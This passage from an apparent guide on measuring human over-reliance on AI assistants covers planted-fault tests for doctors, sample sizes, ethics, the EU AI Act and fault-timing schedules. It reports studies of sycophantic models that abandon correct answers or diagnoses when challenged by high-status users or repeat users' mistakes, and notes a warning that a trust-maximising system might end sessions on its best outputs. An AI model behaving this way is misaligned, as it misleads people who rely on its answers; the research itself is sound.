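Detecting a change is harder still. Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. If every fault is an independent case, the number needed in each period is:

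n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 62

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection (the test's power), and the 0.8 is the average of the two catch rates. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 80%, would take 199 faults in each period.

A single doctor who receives 1,000 drafts a month, with one planted fault per thousand, would take more than five years to receive 62 faults. With five planted faults a month, she would take just over a year, and the tester would then need another year for the second period.

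The practical solution is to pool results across people. If 20 doctors each receive five faults in the first month and five in the sixth, there are 100 faults in each period. They are worth fewer than 100 independent cases, though, because a careful doctor tends to catch most of hers and a careless one tends to miss most of his. The usual correction divides the total by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of faults per person and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's results are. It is 0 if faults given to the same doctor are no more alike than faults given to different doctors, and 1 if each doctor catches either all of them or none. With an ICC of 0.1, the divisor is 1.4 and the 100 faults are worth about 71 independent ones, which is enough. With an ICC of 0.3, they are worth only about 45.

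This correction applies when the two periods involve different people. When the same doctors take part in both, fewer faults may be enough, because lasting differences between the doctors largely cancel out, unless some get much worse and others do not. Ho and colleagues handled repeated results with a statistical model that gave each employee their own starting level and accounted for which email they had received. The same kind of model would suit planted faults.

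Pooled results describe the group, but they can hide differences between individuals. If 16 doctors catch every fault and four catch none, the catch rate is 80%, the same as if all 20 caught four faults out of five. Five faults are too few to judge any one doctor, but a doctor who misses all five should work through a longer set of cases in a training setting.

The tester also has to count how often people reject or needlessly rewrite correct drafts. Otherwise a doctor who has become suspicious of everything will look like one who has become better at spotting errors. It also helps to write down which results would lead to which actions before anyone sees the data.

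### Who knows?

Hunter and colleagues think that unannounced drills give the most accurate picture of behaviour. But complete secrecy is hard to defend, and staff who discover it may distrust everything the assistant produces afterwards. At UC San Diego Health, employees knew that fake phishing emails would come but not when. Staff in a reliance test can similarly be told to expect planted faults, but not when they will appear or what kind they will be.

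Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted faults probably overstate how well reviewers catch real ones, because people who know that a test is under way may check more carefully than usual. The tester can estimate how much by having an independent colleague check a random sample of ordinary drafts. If doctors catch 90% of planted faults but only 60% of comparable natural ones, the result from planted faults is too favourable. There may be few natural faults to count, so this comparison will often be rough.

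The consequences of failing also affect behaviour. Under EU rules, airport screeners who miss too many projected threats must have further training and pass a test before they return to work. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes that companies often attach consequences, or the threat of them, to phishing tests. UC San Diego Health instead assured staff that their results would not affect their employment. Such an assurance is better for measuring ordinary reliance, because people who fear for their jobs have reason to warn one another about planted faults or rewrite good drafts to be safe. Managers need to see only the group's results, while one person outside the management line keeps the list of faults and a senior clinician can stop the test.

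### Limiting the harm

Faults planted in live work show what people do under ordinary pressure, but they can hurt someone. Hunter and colleagues would decide whether to run drills in live work based on how confident the tester is of stopping a drill before it does serious damage. They consider the risk fairly low for doctors' emails, because the software can block any email a doctor tries to send during a drill, and doctors can suspend the drills when something urgent comes up. For nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a dedicated training environment.

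Testing in training sessions is safer than testing in live work but less realistic, since an hour spent on stored cases is quite different from clearing drafts between appointments. A long test can use both settings. For example, the tester might plant wrong appointment times in live drafts and keep dangerous drug combinations for training sessions with the same doctors.

A doctor who accepts a wrong dose in an email may repeat it over the phone that afternoon, even if the email is blocked. She should therefore hear about that kind of fault at once, even though the feedback may affect her later results. She can hear about a wrong appointment time later, as long as the software sends the patient the right one.

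Testing personal advice calls for more caution, because no one else checks the advice before the user acts on it. A researcher should not give participants a false tax deadline and hope to correct it in time. Participants could instead agree to complete an invented person's tax return once a month, knowing that some of the chatbot's answers would be wrong. They will probably check that return more carefully than their own, so the test would be better evidence of whether they can catch such errors than of whether they usually do.

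UC San Diego's review board classed Ho and colleagues' work as outside human-subjects research because the organisation had already collected the data and the researchers received them in anonymous form. Those reasons don't apply to a study that plants false medical information, so researchers planning one should expect a full ethical review.

### The debrief

Hunter and colleagues recommend following each drill with a debrief that explains its purpose and makes clear that people should neither ignore the AI nor follow it blindly, since someone who has just failed a drill may start rejecting good advice. They also advise watching for anxiety among staff and for people who avoid the drills by using AI systems their employer doesn't monitor. In a test that runs for months, immediate debriefs would change later results, so it makes sense to wait until the end of each measurement period, except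 for urgent corrections.

Phishing studies suggest that a debrief alone will not change much. At UC San Diego Health, employees who clicked on a fake link went straight to training material, except for a randomly chosen control group who saw an error page. Across all the emails, the trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. Ho and colleagues also describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received training later failed more often than people who received none.

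These trials tested web pages that people could close, so a conversation with a colleague might work better. They are still a good reason to measure the catch rate again after a debrief instead of assuming it has improved. An organisation that mainly wants to miss fewer errors could also have a second person check the work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve detection over double screening.

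### Trials, field studies and simulated users

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of studying how people interact with AI over time. The table summarises the comparison, and its last column lists possible ways to use each design to test reliance.

| Design | Main strengths | Main weaknesses | Use in a reliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Random assignment can show what caused a change | People drop out, act differently when observed, and usually take part for only weeks | Comparing different schedules of planted faults |
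| Field study | Records natural behaviour across many people and tasks | Cannot establish causes; companies hold most of the data; chats may reveal private matters | Finding out how often the AI is wrong and how people normally check it |
| Simulated users | Can explore harmful situations without exposing anyone to them | Drift into unrealistic behaviour over long periods and can reproduce stereotypes | Rehearsing the software and the schedule |

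Simulated users are language models that play the part of a person. Testing with them could reveal that a planted fault never reaches the screen, but it cannot show how often real doctors catch planted faults. The main purpose of the test is to study those doctors' habits over six months.

The best choice for a workplace is probably a controlled trial run during ordinary work. The controlled studies Mitchell and colleagues give as examples lasted three to twelve weeks and asked participants to talk to a chatbot on a schedule. The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health ran for eight months with random assignment, and it lost few people because they only had to do their jobs. Each of its five groups began with about 3,950 employees and never fell below about 3,700.

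Studies that rely on volunteers lose far more participants. About a third of the gig drivers in Chen and colleagues' study dropped out within two weeks, so a tester who needs 20 people at the end might have to recruit 30. Those who leave may also differ from those who stay, which would bias the results. If the 20 doctors who finish catch 90% of the faults, and the ten who left would have caught only half, the rate for all 30 would be about 77%. The tester can get some idea of the size of this bias by comparing the two groups' early results.

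Observation can also change how people behave. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may use a chatbot differently when they know someone is logging their conversations, and that those willing to take part may be unusual. Using records the software already keeps is less intrusive than asking people to fill in a form after every draft, but they still need to know what the tester will read, particularly when they discuss health or money.

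Finally, the supplier may update the model during the study. If the catch rate then falls, the doctors may have become less careful, or the new drafts may be so fluent that errors are harder to spot. The simplest remedy is to keep the same version throughout. When that isn't possible, the tester can give the system the same set of requests every week and score the answers to see when their quality changes. The tester should treat the time before and after a substantial update as separate periods. A randomly assigned comparison group also helps, because an update that reaches everyone at the same time cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups, though it may affect one schedule more than another.

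### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under paragraph 4 of the article, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system must be supplied to the organisation using it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand what it can and cannot do, detect unexpected performance, and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, known as automation bias.

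Awareness is a modest requirement, since a doctor may know about automation bias and still approve a wrong dose. The article does not require planted faults or set a minimum catch rate. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that its awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The employer controls much of that context, such as how many drafts a doctor must clear in a day.

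The duty does not yet apply. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

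## Challenging the AI's authority

In an authority challenge, someone contradicts or questions the AI's answer, and the tester watches whether the user weighs reasons or defers to status. The test is useful because planted faults show how often a person catches an error, but not why the person accepted everything else. A doctor who sends a draft after a glance may be relying on the assistant's good record with that kind of letter, or she may be deferring to it because it is a computer or because the practice's managers chose it. Her behaviour looks the same in both cases until there is a reason to doubt a draft.

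### When deference is justified

Deferring to an AI system can be reasonable, since nobody can check everything. Two philosophical accounts of authority help show when deference makes sense and when it should stop.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gives an account of authority over what people do. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) quotes its central claim, the normal justification thesis. The thesis is that one person normally has authority over another if the second person would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The directive is then a "pre-emptive" reason, which replaces at least some of the person's own reasons instead of being one more to weigh. A rule about which side of the road to drive on is one example.

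Stephen Darwall objected to Raz's thesis with the case of a financial expert. Darwall might save better for retirement if he simply did as the expert told him, so the thesis seems to give her authority over him, yet she has no right to his obedience. Raz replied that the expert has authority over what Darwall should believe, but not over what he does. Once Darwall believes her about which fund is best, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do.

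An AI adviser is in much the same position as the expert. On Raz's account, a user has reason to defer to it only on questions where it does better than the user would. McBride reads Raz as also requiring that the user be able to know this. The user should therefore stop deferring when they would do better alone or can no longer tell whether the AI does better. Dr Shah has learned that the assistant gets recently changed doses wrong, so she is right to defer to it on routine letters but not on letters with those doses. An unannounced update could remove her grounds for deferring even if it improved the drafts, because she would have no record of how the new version performs.

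Linda Zagzebski applies Raz's idea to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says a person should let an authority's belief replace their own reasons if they conscientiously judge that this is more likely to lead them to the truth than working it out themselves. She allows that even a satnav can be an authority in this sense, though a weaker one than a person. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* adds that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite too. So someone who defers for good reasons will accept a planted fault as readily as a correct answer, unless something else draws attention to it.

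Arnon Keren objects that a person who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgement. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 questions they disagree on about 23, and the AI is right on 19 of those, so following the AI is better than overruling it. But if the person suspended judgement on all 23, they would miss 19 true beliefs and avoid 4 false ones. That is worthwhile if a false belief does more than 4.75 times as much harm as a true one does good. A false belief about a drug dose could easily be that harmful, and a doctor who suspends judgement can look the dose up.

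Zagzebski replies that an authority can also say that a question is unsettled, so people still do best by following it, even when it tells them to withhold judgement. She accepts that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than gaining true ones may reasonably withhold judgement more often. Her reply works less well for an AI system that rarely expresses doubt.

She also says that a church member may conclude after careful reflection that one teaching is wrong and still accept the church's authority. If this happens often, though, it undermines the belief that the church is generally more likely to be right. Likewise, one well-founded disagreement with an AI gives a user reason to reject that answer, while repeated disagreements give them reason to stop deferring to it on that kind of question. This only works for people who sometimes check the AI's answers, since those who never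 check won't find any disagreements.

### Robots that had visibly failed

People sometimes keep deferring to a machine after watching it fail. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) describes an earlier University of Hertfordshire experiment with a household robot. People who met a faulty version rated it less reliable, competent and trustworthy than those who met a working one. Yet more than half of participants carried out odd requests from the robot, such as pouring orange juice over a plant.

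Sarkar and colleagues then tried a factory setting, in which a robot helped people build a toy racing car against the clock. In some conditions the robot failed to pick up parts, gave wrong instructions or did both. These faults did not significantly change how competent or trustworthy people thought it was. The study measured people's ratings of the robot rather than whether they obeyed strange requests, so it does not replicate the orange juice result.

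The household participants may also have been humouring the experimenters, and watering a plant with the wrong liquid carries little risk. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, reports that people comply more, even with irrational commands, when a robot is in the room than when it appears on a screen. Rezaei Khavas also warns that trust may mean something quite different in an emergency evacuation, where the person's safety is at stake. These older results are a reason to test whether people keep following an AI system after seeing it fail, but we can't use them to estimate how many chatbot users would.

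### Four ways to challenge an answer

The most direct challenge is a second source that contradicts the AI. After the doctor accepts a draft, a colleague's note might give a different dose. The tester should vary who the colleague is, because a doctor who changes the dose for a senior partner but not for a nurse with the same information has only switched from deferring to the AI to deferring to the partner.

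The tester can also show evidence not attributed to any person that contradicts the AI's answer. The letter from the tax office was evidence of this kind for the man whose chatbot had given him a different filing deadline.

Testers can also ask the user to defend the answer. A doctor who says "her kidney results came back low on Tuesday" gives a reason for the dose. One who says "it has been right about every dose I've checked" cites the system's record, which Raz and Zagzebski would both accept as grounds for deferring. A doctor who says only "that's what the system said" offers neither a reason nor a record. But people can invent reasons afterwards, and the question may prompt a check they would have skipped. It is safer to ask only in some cases, and after recording the person's decision.

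Finally, the tester can present the same advice as coming from a person or from an AI. If the wording is identical, any difference in how often people follow it must come from the label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) showed people advice in three styles, with no label, the correct label or a false one. Even without labels, readers thought the source of the AI-style advice more knowledgeable than the source of the expert-style advice, so hiding the label does not hide every sign of status. The same readers found the expert style easier to read and less likely to mislead, and were about equally willing to rely on either.

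In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), labels mainly affected how knowledgeable people thought the source was, while style mainly affected how they judged the message. The two effects were additive, with no sign that a label mattered more for one style than another.

An AI label does not always increase trust. Readers in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) trusted comments labelled as human more than comments labelled as AI, and people who used AI more were still susceptible to the labels. A label test can therefore reveal unjustified distrust as well as deference. Asking participants afterwards what label they saw is also useful, because about 14% of those shown the AI label in this study did not identify it correctly. All three studies measured opinions or intentions, so a reliance test should record whether people act on the advice.

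Participants may also have a good reason to prefer advice with the assistant's name on it, such as the assistant having been right about doses more often than the locum doctor. To isolate the effect of status, the tester has to give both sources the same record, for instance by letting participants watch each one answer 40 stored cases and get 36 right.

### Right or wrong, with or without evidence

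A person who drops the AI's answer when challenged may be open to reasons or simply giving way to whoever spoke last. To tell these apart, the tester independently varies whether the AI was right and whether the challenge includes evidence.

| | Challenge without evidence | Challenge with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Keep the answer, after a quick check if one is available | Examine the evidence, find out why it fails, and keep the answer |
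| AI wrong | Check the answer, and drop it if the check reveals the error | Drop the answer |

Suppose the chatbot gives the right tax deadline and a friend says, "That can't be right." The man may look it up, but he has no reason to change his plans. If the friend shows him an official letter with another date, he should read it closely, and he may notice that it refers to last year's return. If the chatbot is wrong and the letter is current, he should use the letter's date.

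The hardest case to score is one where the AI's answer is wrong and is challenged without evidence. If the man can check the date in a minute and doesn't, he has missed a chance to catch the error. If he has no way to check, keeping the answer isn't much of a mistake, for the same reason that missing an undetectable planted fault isn't.

The tester should challenge right and wrong answers equally often. Colleagues normally object more when something is wrong, so even an objection without reasons is at least weak evidence of an error. If the tester challenges only wrong answers, participants will learn that a challenge means an error, and someone who always gives in will get a perfect score. Challenging right answers gives people false doubts, so it calls for the same precautions as planting faults.

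Label experiments are an established method, and researchers have tested AI models in at least three of the four cells. Applying the whole grid to people and repeating it over months is a new combination that nobody has yet validated.

### Scoring the challenges

A simple score subtracts one rate from another:

discrimination = share of wrong AI answers abandoned − share of right AI answers abandoned

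Three invented users show why the tester needs to report both rates as well as the difference.

| User | Abandons wrong answers | Abandons right answers | Discrimination | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 75% | 5 points | Yields to anyone |
| Ben | 5% | 2% | 3 points | Defers to the AI |
| Cara | 70% | 10% | 60 points | Discriminates |

Ana would rank first on a test that challenged only wrong answers, because she rejects more of them than Cara does, and Ben would rank first on a test that challenged only right answers. Ana and Ben get almost the same discrimination score for opposite reasons, and they need different help. Ana has to learn to ask what a challenge is based on, while Ben has to learn to take challenges seriously.

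The tester should calculate the score separately for challenges with and without evidence. A score of 60 when the challenge includes a current tax letter shows that Cara responds to evidence someone gives her. The same score after a bare "Are you sure?" would be more impressive, because she must have found the errors herself.

Individual scores are imprecise. If Cara abandons 14 of 20 wrong answers and 2 of 20 right ones, the 95% margin of error on her 60 points is about 24 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish her from Ana or Ben, but not to detect a modest change between spring and autumn. Pooling results across users reduces the error, as it does with planted faults. If the group's score falls, the two rates help explain why. A drop from 70% to 30% in wrong answers abandoned suggests growing deference to the AI, while a rise from 10% to 50% in right answers abandoned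 suggests that people have lost confidence in it, or in their own ability to defend what it tells them.

### When the user pushes back on the AI

People themselves also challenge the AI, often just by asking "Are you sure?", and treat its reply as a second opinion. This helps only if the model keeps its answer when it was right and concedes when it was wrong.

Models differ widely in how often they back down when challenged. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to scripted objections. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies and softened it in 18%. The rate at which they abandoned it ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model.

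A third of replies contained an apology, but 59% of those kept the original claim, so a user could easily mistake an apology for a correction. The study provides little evidence about whether models concede real mistakes, because about 96% of their first answers to factual questions were right.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often a model gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones when challenged. After Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had answered multiple-choice questions, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With replies limited to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the model gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Its discrimination, the second rate minus the first, rose from about 4 percentage points to 30. The longer replies turned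 a small and uncertain loss of accuracy into a gain of 5.7 percentage points.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports, less encouragingly, that empty challenges led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. Differences in reply length might explain some of the disagreement with Lee's results, but so might differences in the models or questions.

Lee also gives a rule for when pushback helps overall. If *c* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers it gives up, challenging every answer raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below

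c ÷ (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies this is 0.432 ÷ 0.568, or 76%. The model started at 66%, so it gained.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Cara's break-even point is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. If her AI is right 95% of the time and someone challenges every answer, she will end up with at most 89 right answers in 100, even if she finds the correct answer each time she abandons a wrong one. She is good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the AI gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so she abandons more right answers than she corrects wrong ones. Routine challenges outside a test should therefore focus on the kinds of question where the AI is known to be weak.

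*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence makes a clearer difference than doubt alone. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", four small open models gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers on average. When a reference note supported the right answer, they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones. When the same note began with "I think", as if it were only the user's opinion, they corrected 40% to 56%. So the apparent source of a challenge can influence a model, as it can a person.

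Training a model to resist pressure can also make it stubborn. In one of the worst cases that Ma and colleagues report, training made a Llama model 33 percentage points less likely to give up right answers on a fact-checking task, but also about 50 points less likely to correct itself when shown evidence. When a supplier claims that a new version is less sycophantic, a tester therefore also needs to know whether it still corrects its mistakes.

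*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on medical cases and found that the user's rank had a large effect. GPT-4o abandoned 96% of its correct diagnoses after three rounds of objections from a simulated chief of medicine, but only 16% when the user just kept asking it to check. GPT-4o is an old model, and even the newest models in any of these studies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, have successors. A tester should therefore put the version people use through the same four cells, allow it full-length replies, and repeat the test after each update.

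### An assistant that repeats the user's mistakes

A model can also defer to the user before anyone objects, if it builds its advice on what the user has already said. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, first alone and then again after discussing them with GPT-4o. The researchers compared the top six items with experts' choices.

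The first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen. The more of these a person started with, the more appeared in the assistant's recommendations. When the assistant repeated a larger share of a person's mistakes, both its advice and the person's final ranking were worse. Repeating all of the mistakes rather than none corresponded to a drop of 0.39 in advice quality and 0.09 in final ranking accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

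These results are preliminary. The researchers did not randomly vary which mistakes the assistant saw, and some items may mislead both people and models, which would produce part of the same pattern. Halfway through, they did randomly assign people to training with either general tips or advice on avoiding sycophantic answers, such as leaving one's own assumptions out of the question. The advice on sycophancy did not reduce the share of mistakes that the assistant repeated any more than the general tips did, but it cut the odds that the assistant would repeat a mistake at exactly the same rank by about three quarters.

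Agreement of this kind gives the user no new reason to believe the answer. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that two drugs are safe together, and an AI system that is right 90% of the time on such yes-or-no questions agrees with her. If it reached its answer independently, she can now be about 95% sure:

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95

Suppose a user is 70% sure of her answer and the AI agrees with it. If the AI would have agreed with whatever she said, she should still be 70% sure, because it was just as likely to agree if she was wrong. If it repeats her view half the time and answers independently the other half, she can be about 80% sure. She cannot tell from the conversation which of these applies.

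A tester can measure how far a model follows its user by asking it the same questions in fresh conversations, half with a user's wrong answer included and half without, and counting the extra errors in the first half. A model that follows its user can also spoil a test of the person. In the three-step sequence behind RAIR and RSR, participants should record their first answer where the AI cannot see it, or the advice may partly repeat that answer. When a second AI system provides the contradiction in an authority challenge, the tester should give it the original question without the first system's answer.

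## Placing faults at different times

A doctor may respond differently to a wrong dose in her first week with a drafting assistant than in her sixth month. In the first week she has no record of good drafts to weigh the error against, and by the sixth month she may have stopped checking the drafts. Planting the same fault at different times can show how much each of these factors matters.

Correct help can also come at the wrong time. A draft may appear before the doctor has read the patient's email, or a warning may arrive after she has pressed send. A tester should vary either the timing of errors or the timing of help, but not both at once, because the first affects what people learn about the AI's reliability and the second affects how much they think for themselves.

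### Early and late errors

Two studies found that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments with a predictive algorithm in which an early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while a late error caused a smaller, temporary drop.

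In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third answer. Trust dropped immediately and recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable each answer was. But every participant saw the error at the same point, so the study cannot show whether a later error would have damaged trust less.

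Other results point the opposite way. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators or social media moderators. Each person saw 14 images that an AI had classified, said whether they agreed, and then saw the correct answer. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as a threat. This happened on the first image, on the last or at a random point, and a control group saw no errors. A separate group of 117 people had helped the researchers sort the possible errors into severe and mild ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image, with these average results:

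| | Error first | Error last | Error at a random point | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-error groups | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Mild-error groups | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

Mild errors made almost no difference to trust, whenever they came. Severe errors reduced trust most when they came last, but the evidence that a late one is worse than an early one is fairly weak. The gap between early (2.98) and late (2.72) severe errors is 0.26, just under twice its standard error if the groups were about equal in size. The significant differences that Freel and colleagues list, all from the military scenario, are between late severe errors and mild errors or none, not between late and early severe errors.

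In *When the AI is wrong*, Mesters also found that people rated an AI as less trustworthy if its errors came late rather than early, but the timing made no significant difference to their reliance. In a simulated chemical plant, 197 people estimated what percentage of an image was orange, saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final estimate. The AI was wrong in 10% of trials. The sample was almost as large as Kahr and colleagues', so its size is no reason to dismiss the result.

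### Why the results conflict

The studies conflict much less when grouped by what they measured. The two that found early errors more damaging to reliance measured what people did, while the two that found late errors more damaging used ratings. Freel and colleagues asked for a single rating at the end, which came right after the late error but 13 correct images after the early one. Kahr and colleagues found that trust falls and then recovers, so a rating at the end would reflect the drop after a late error but miss the drop after an early one.

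Averaging reliance over a whole session can create the opposite bias. Suppose a person normally follows 80% of an AI's advice, but follows only 50% for four cases after any error. If the error comes in case 3 of 14, the person's average is 71%. If it comes in case 12, only two cases remain and the average is 76%. The early error seems to reduce reliance more, although the person reacted to both in the same way. Testers can avoid this by comparing equal numbers of cases before and after each error.

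Mesters found no difference in reliance, and the choice of measure does not explain why. Mesters suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors, which is plausible because it is hard to judge by eye whether an image is 43% or 48% orange. Freel and colleagues' participants could hardly miss an error, since they saw the correct answer every time. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) also suggests that visibility matters. When people who saw outcomes had trusted the AI and it had done worse than they would have, their trust fell in the next case. But the timing of the errors affected trust ratings in Mesters's study, which should not have happened if nobody had noticed them. Perhaps enough people noticed to lower the ratings without changing how they used the advice.

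The task may matter too. In *When Algorithms Err*, timing no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how they used the predictions. Mesters's participants had such control, because they could move their estimates as far towards the AI's as they liked. Kahr and colleagues' participants also judged each case before and after the advice, but timing still affected their reliance. Anthis and colleagues varied whether a diagram-making AI failed on easy or hard tasks. This changed how well people expected the AI to perform but did not significantly change how much they used it.

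None of these explanations settles the matter, and the experiments were short. In Kahr's and Freel's experiments, a "late" error came no later than the fourteenth case, and a doctor might see that many cases on her first morning.

### How much should one error matter?

Reacting more strongly to an early error can be reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about an AI can estimate its accuracy with Laplace's rule of succession, an old result from probability theory:

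estimated accuracy = (right answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2)

Before the AI has answered anything, the estimate is 50%. If its first answer is wrong, the estimate falls to 33%, a drop of 17 percentage points. If it gives 13 right answers and then a wrong one, the estimate falls from 93% to 88%, a drop of about 6 points. People should react more to the early error because they have little other evidence.

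But the difference should fade. After one wrong answer followed by 13 right ones, the estimate is also 88%. By this standard, the recovery Kahr and colleagues observed looks sound, while the persistent loss in *When Algorithms Err* looks like an overreaction if the algorithm performed well afterwards.

The rule assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same. If a supplier may have updated the system last week, recent answers are better evidence about the current version than old ones, and a late error deserves more weight than an early one. Users who don't know about updates cannot easily tell which assumption to make.

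### Ending on good outputs

People may give recent cases extra weight even when nothing has changed, a tendency known as recency bias. Suppose a person gives each case 80% as much weight as the one after it. If the AI makes one error in 14 cases, it is right 93% of the time, but to this person it would seem about 79% accurate if the error came last and 99% accurate if it came first. The 80% is invented, but any weighting that favours recent cases would make the AI seem less accurate when the error comes late than when it comes early.

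A participant in Freel and colleagues' study who saw an error on the first image wrote that the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." The researchers warn that a company could raise its ratings by ending sessions with its best outputs, and that a system trained to maximise trust might learn to do so without anyone intending it, though they tested neither possibility.

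A tester can easily produce the same distortion by accident. If the assistant asks doctors for a rating whenever they finish a batch of letters, and the hardest letters usually come first, the ratings will be too high. It is better to ask on fixed dates, record the last few outputs before each rating, and ask doctors to estimate how many of the past month's drafts were right. A rise in the ratings means little if the estimates and the catch rate stay the same.

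### Four schedules for the same six faults

The following schedule is assembled here from these experiments and has not been validated. Suppose 72 doctors are about to start using the assistant, and each will receive about 250 drafts a week. The tester randomly assigns 18 doctors to each of four schedules:

| Schedule | Weeks with planted faults | Faults in each of those weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
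| Clustered | 6 | 6 |
| Spread | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 | 1 |
| Late | 10, 11 and 12 | 2 |

Every doctor receives the same six faults, labelled A to F. Some will be harder to spot than others, so within each schedule three doctors receive them in each of these orders:

- A B F C E D
- B C A D F E
- C D B E A F
- D E C F B A
- E F D A C B
- F A E B D C

Across the four schedules, each fault appears once in every position and directly follows every other fault exactly once. A doctor cannot go through all four schedules, because a person can experience a new assistant's first failure only once. For the same reason, doctors who have already used the assistant for six months cannot take part in the early schedule.

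Each schedule produces 108 chances to catch a fault. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, these are equivalent to 72 independent cases, which is enough for a good chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 90% and 70%.

Testers should tell every doctor about each fault at the end of the day, whether or not the doctor caught it. They should usually hold back feedback, but here they want to see how doctors react to a failure, and doctors cannot react to one they don't know about.

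To look for a slow loss of vigilance, the tester compares the catch rates of the early and late groups. Both are meeting planted faults for the first time, but the late group has already used the assistant for nine weeks. To look for an overreaction, the tester counts how many correct drafts the early group needlessly rewrites and subtracts the late group's figure for the same week. The subtraction matters because all new users may rewrite a lot at first. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

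| Pattern | Early group's catch rate | Late group's catch rate | Early group's extra needless rewrites in week 4 | The same in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loss of vigilance | 90% | 60% | 2 points | 0 points |
| Overreaction to a first failure | 90% | 88% | 25 points | 20 points |
| Sound adjustment | 90% | 88% | 6 points | 0 points |

The late group might also catch fewer faults because its doctors have lost skill rather than attention. Repeating the unaided baseline in week 12 helps distinguish the two. Comparing the late and spread groups in weeks 10 to 12 gives a rough check on whether planting faults regularly keeps doctors alert, though the spread group receives only 36 faults then.

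How strongly doctors should react to the cluster depends on how often the assistant is normally wrong. If 5% of its drafts are wrong, a doctor sees 12 or 13 bad drafts in an ordinary week, and six more would be worse than usual but not extraordinary. If only one draft in a thousand is wrong, six in a week are strong evidence that something has broken. A sensible doctor would then check every draft closely until the assistant had produced a long run of good ones. The cluster lasts only a week, so a lasting fall in quality still needs its own test.

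Researchers know less about the effect of clustering faults than about the effect of their order. Peters and Scharlau's participants received most of their bad advice in three consecutive blocks and later used good advice about as well as before. But no group received the same bad advice spread out, so the experiments cannot show whether clustering mattered.

*When Algorithms Err* suggests that early faults could put staff off a useful system for a long time. So at the end of the trial, the tester should tell the early group how often the assistant was wrong, apart from the planted faults. A test of personal advice can use 12 sessions with invented tax returns instead of 12 weeks of real work.

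### Help that nobody asked for

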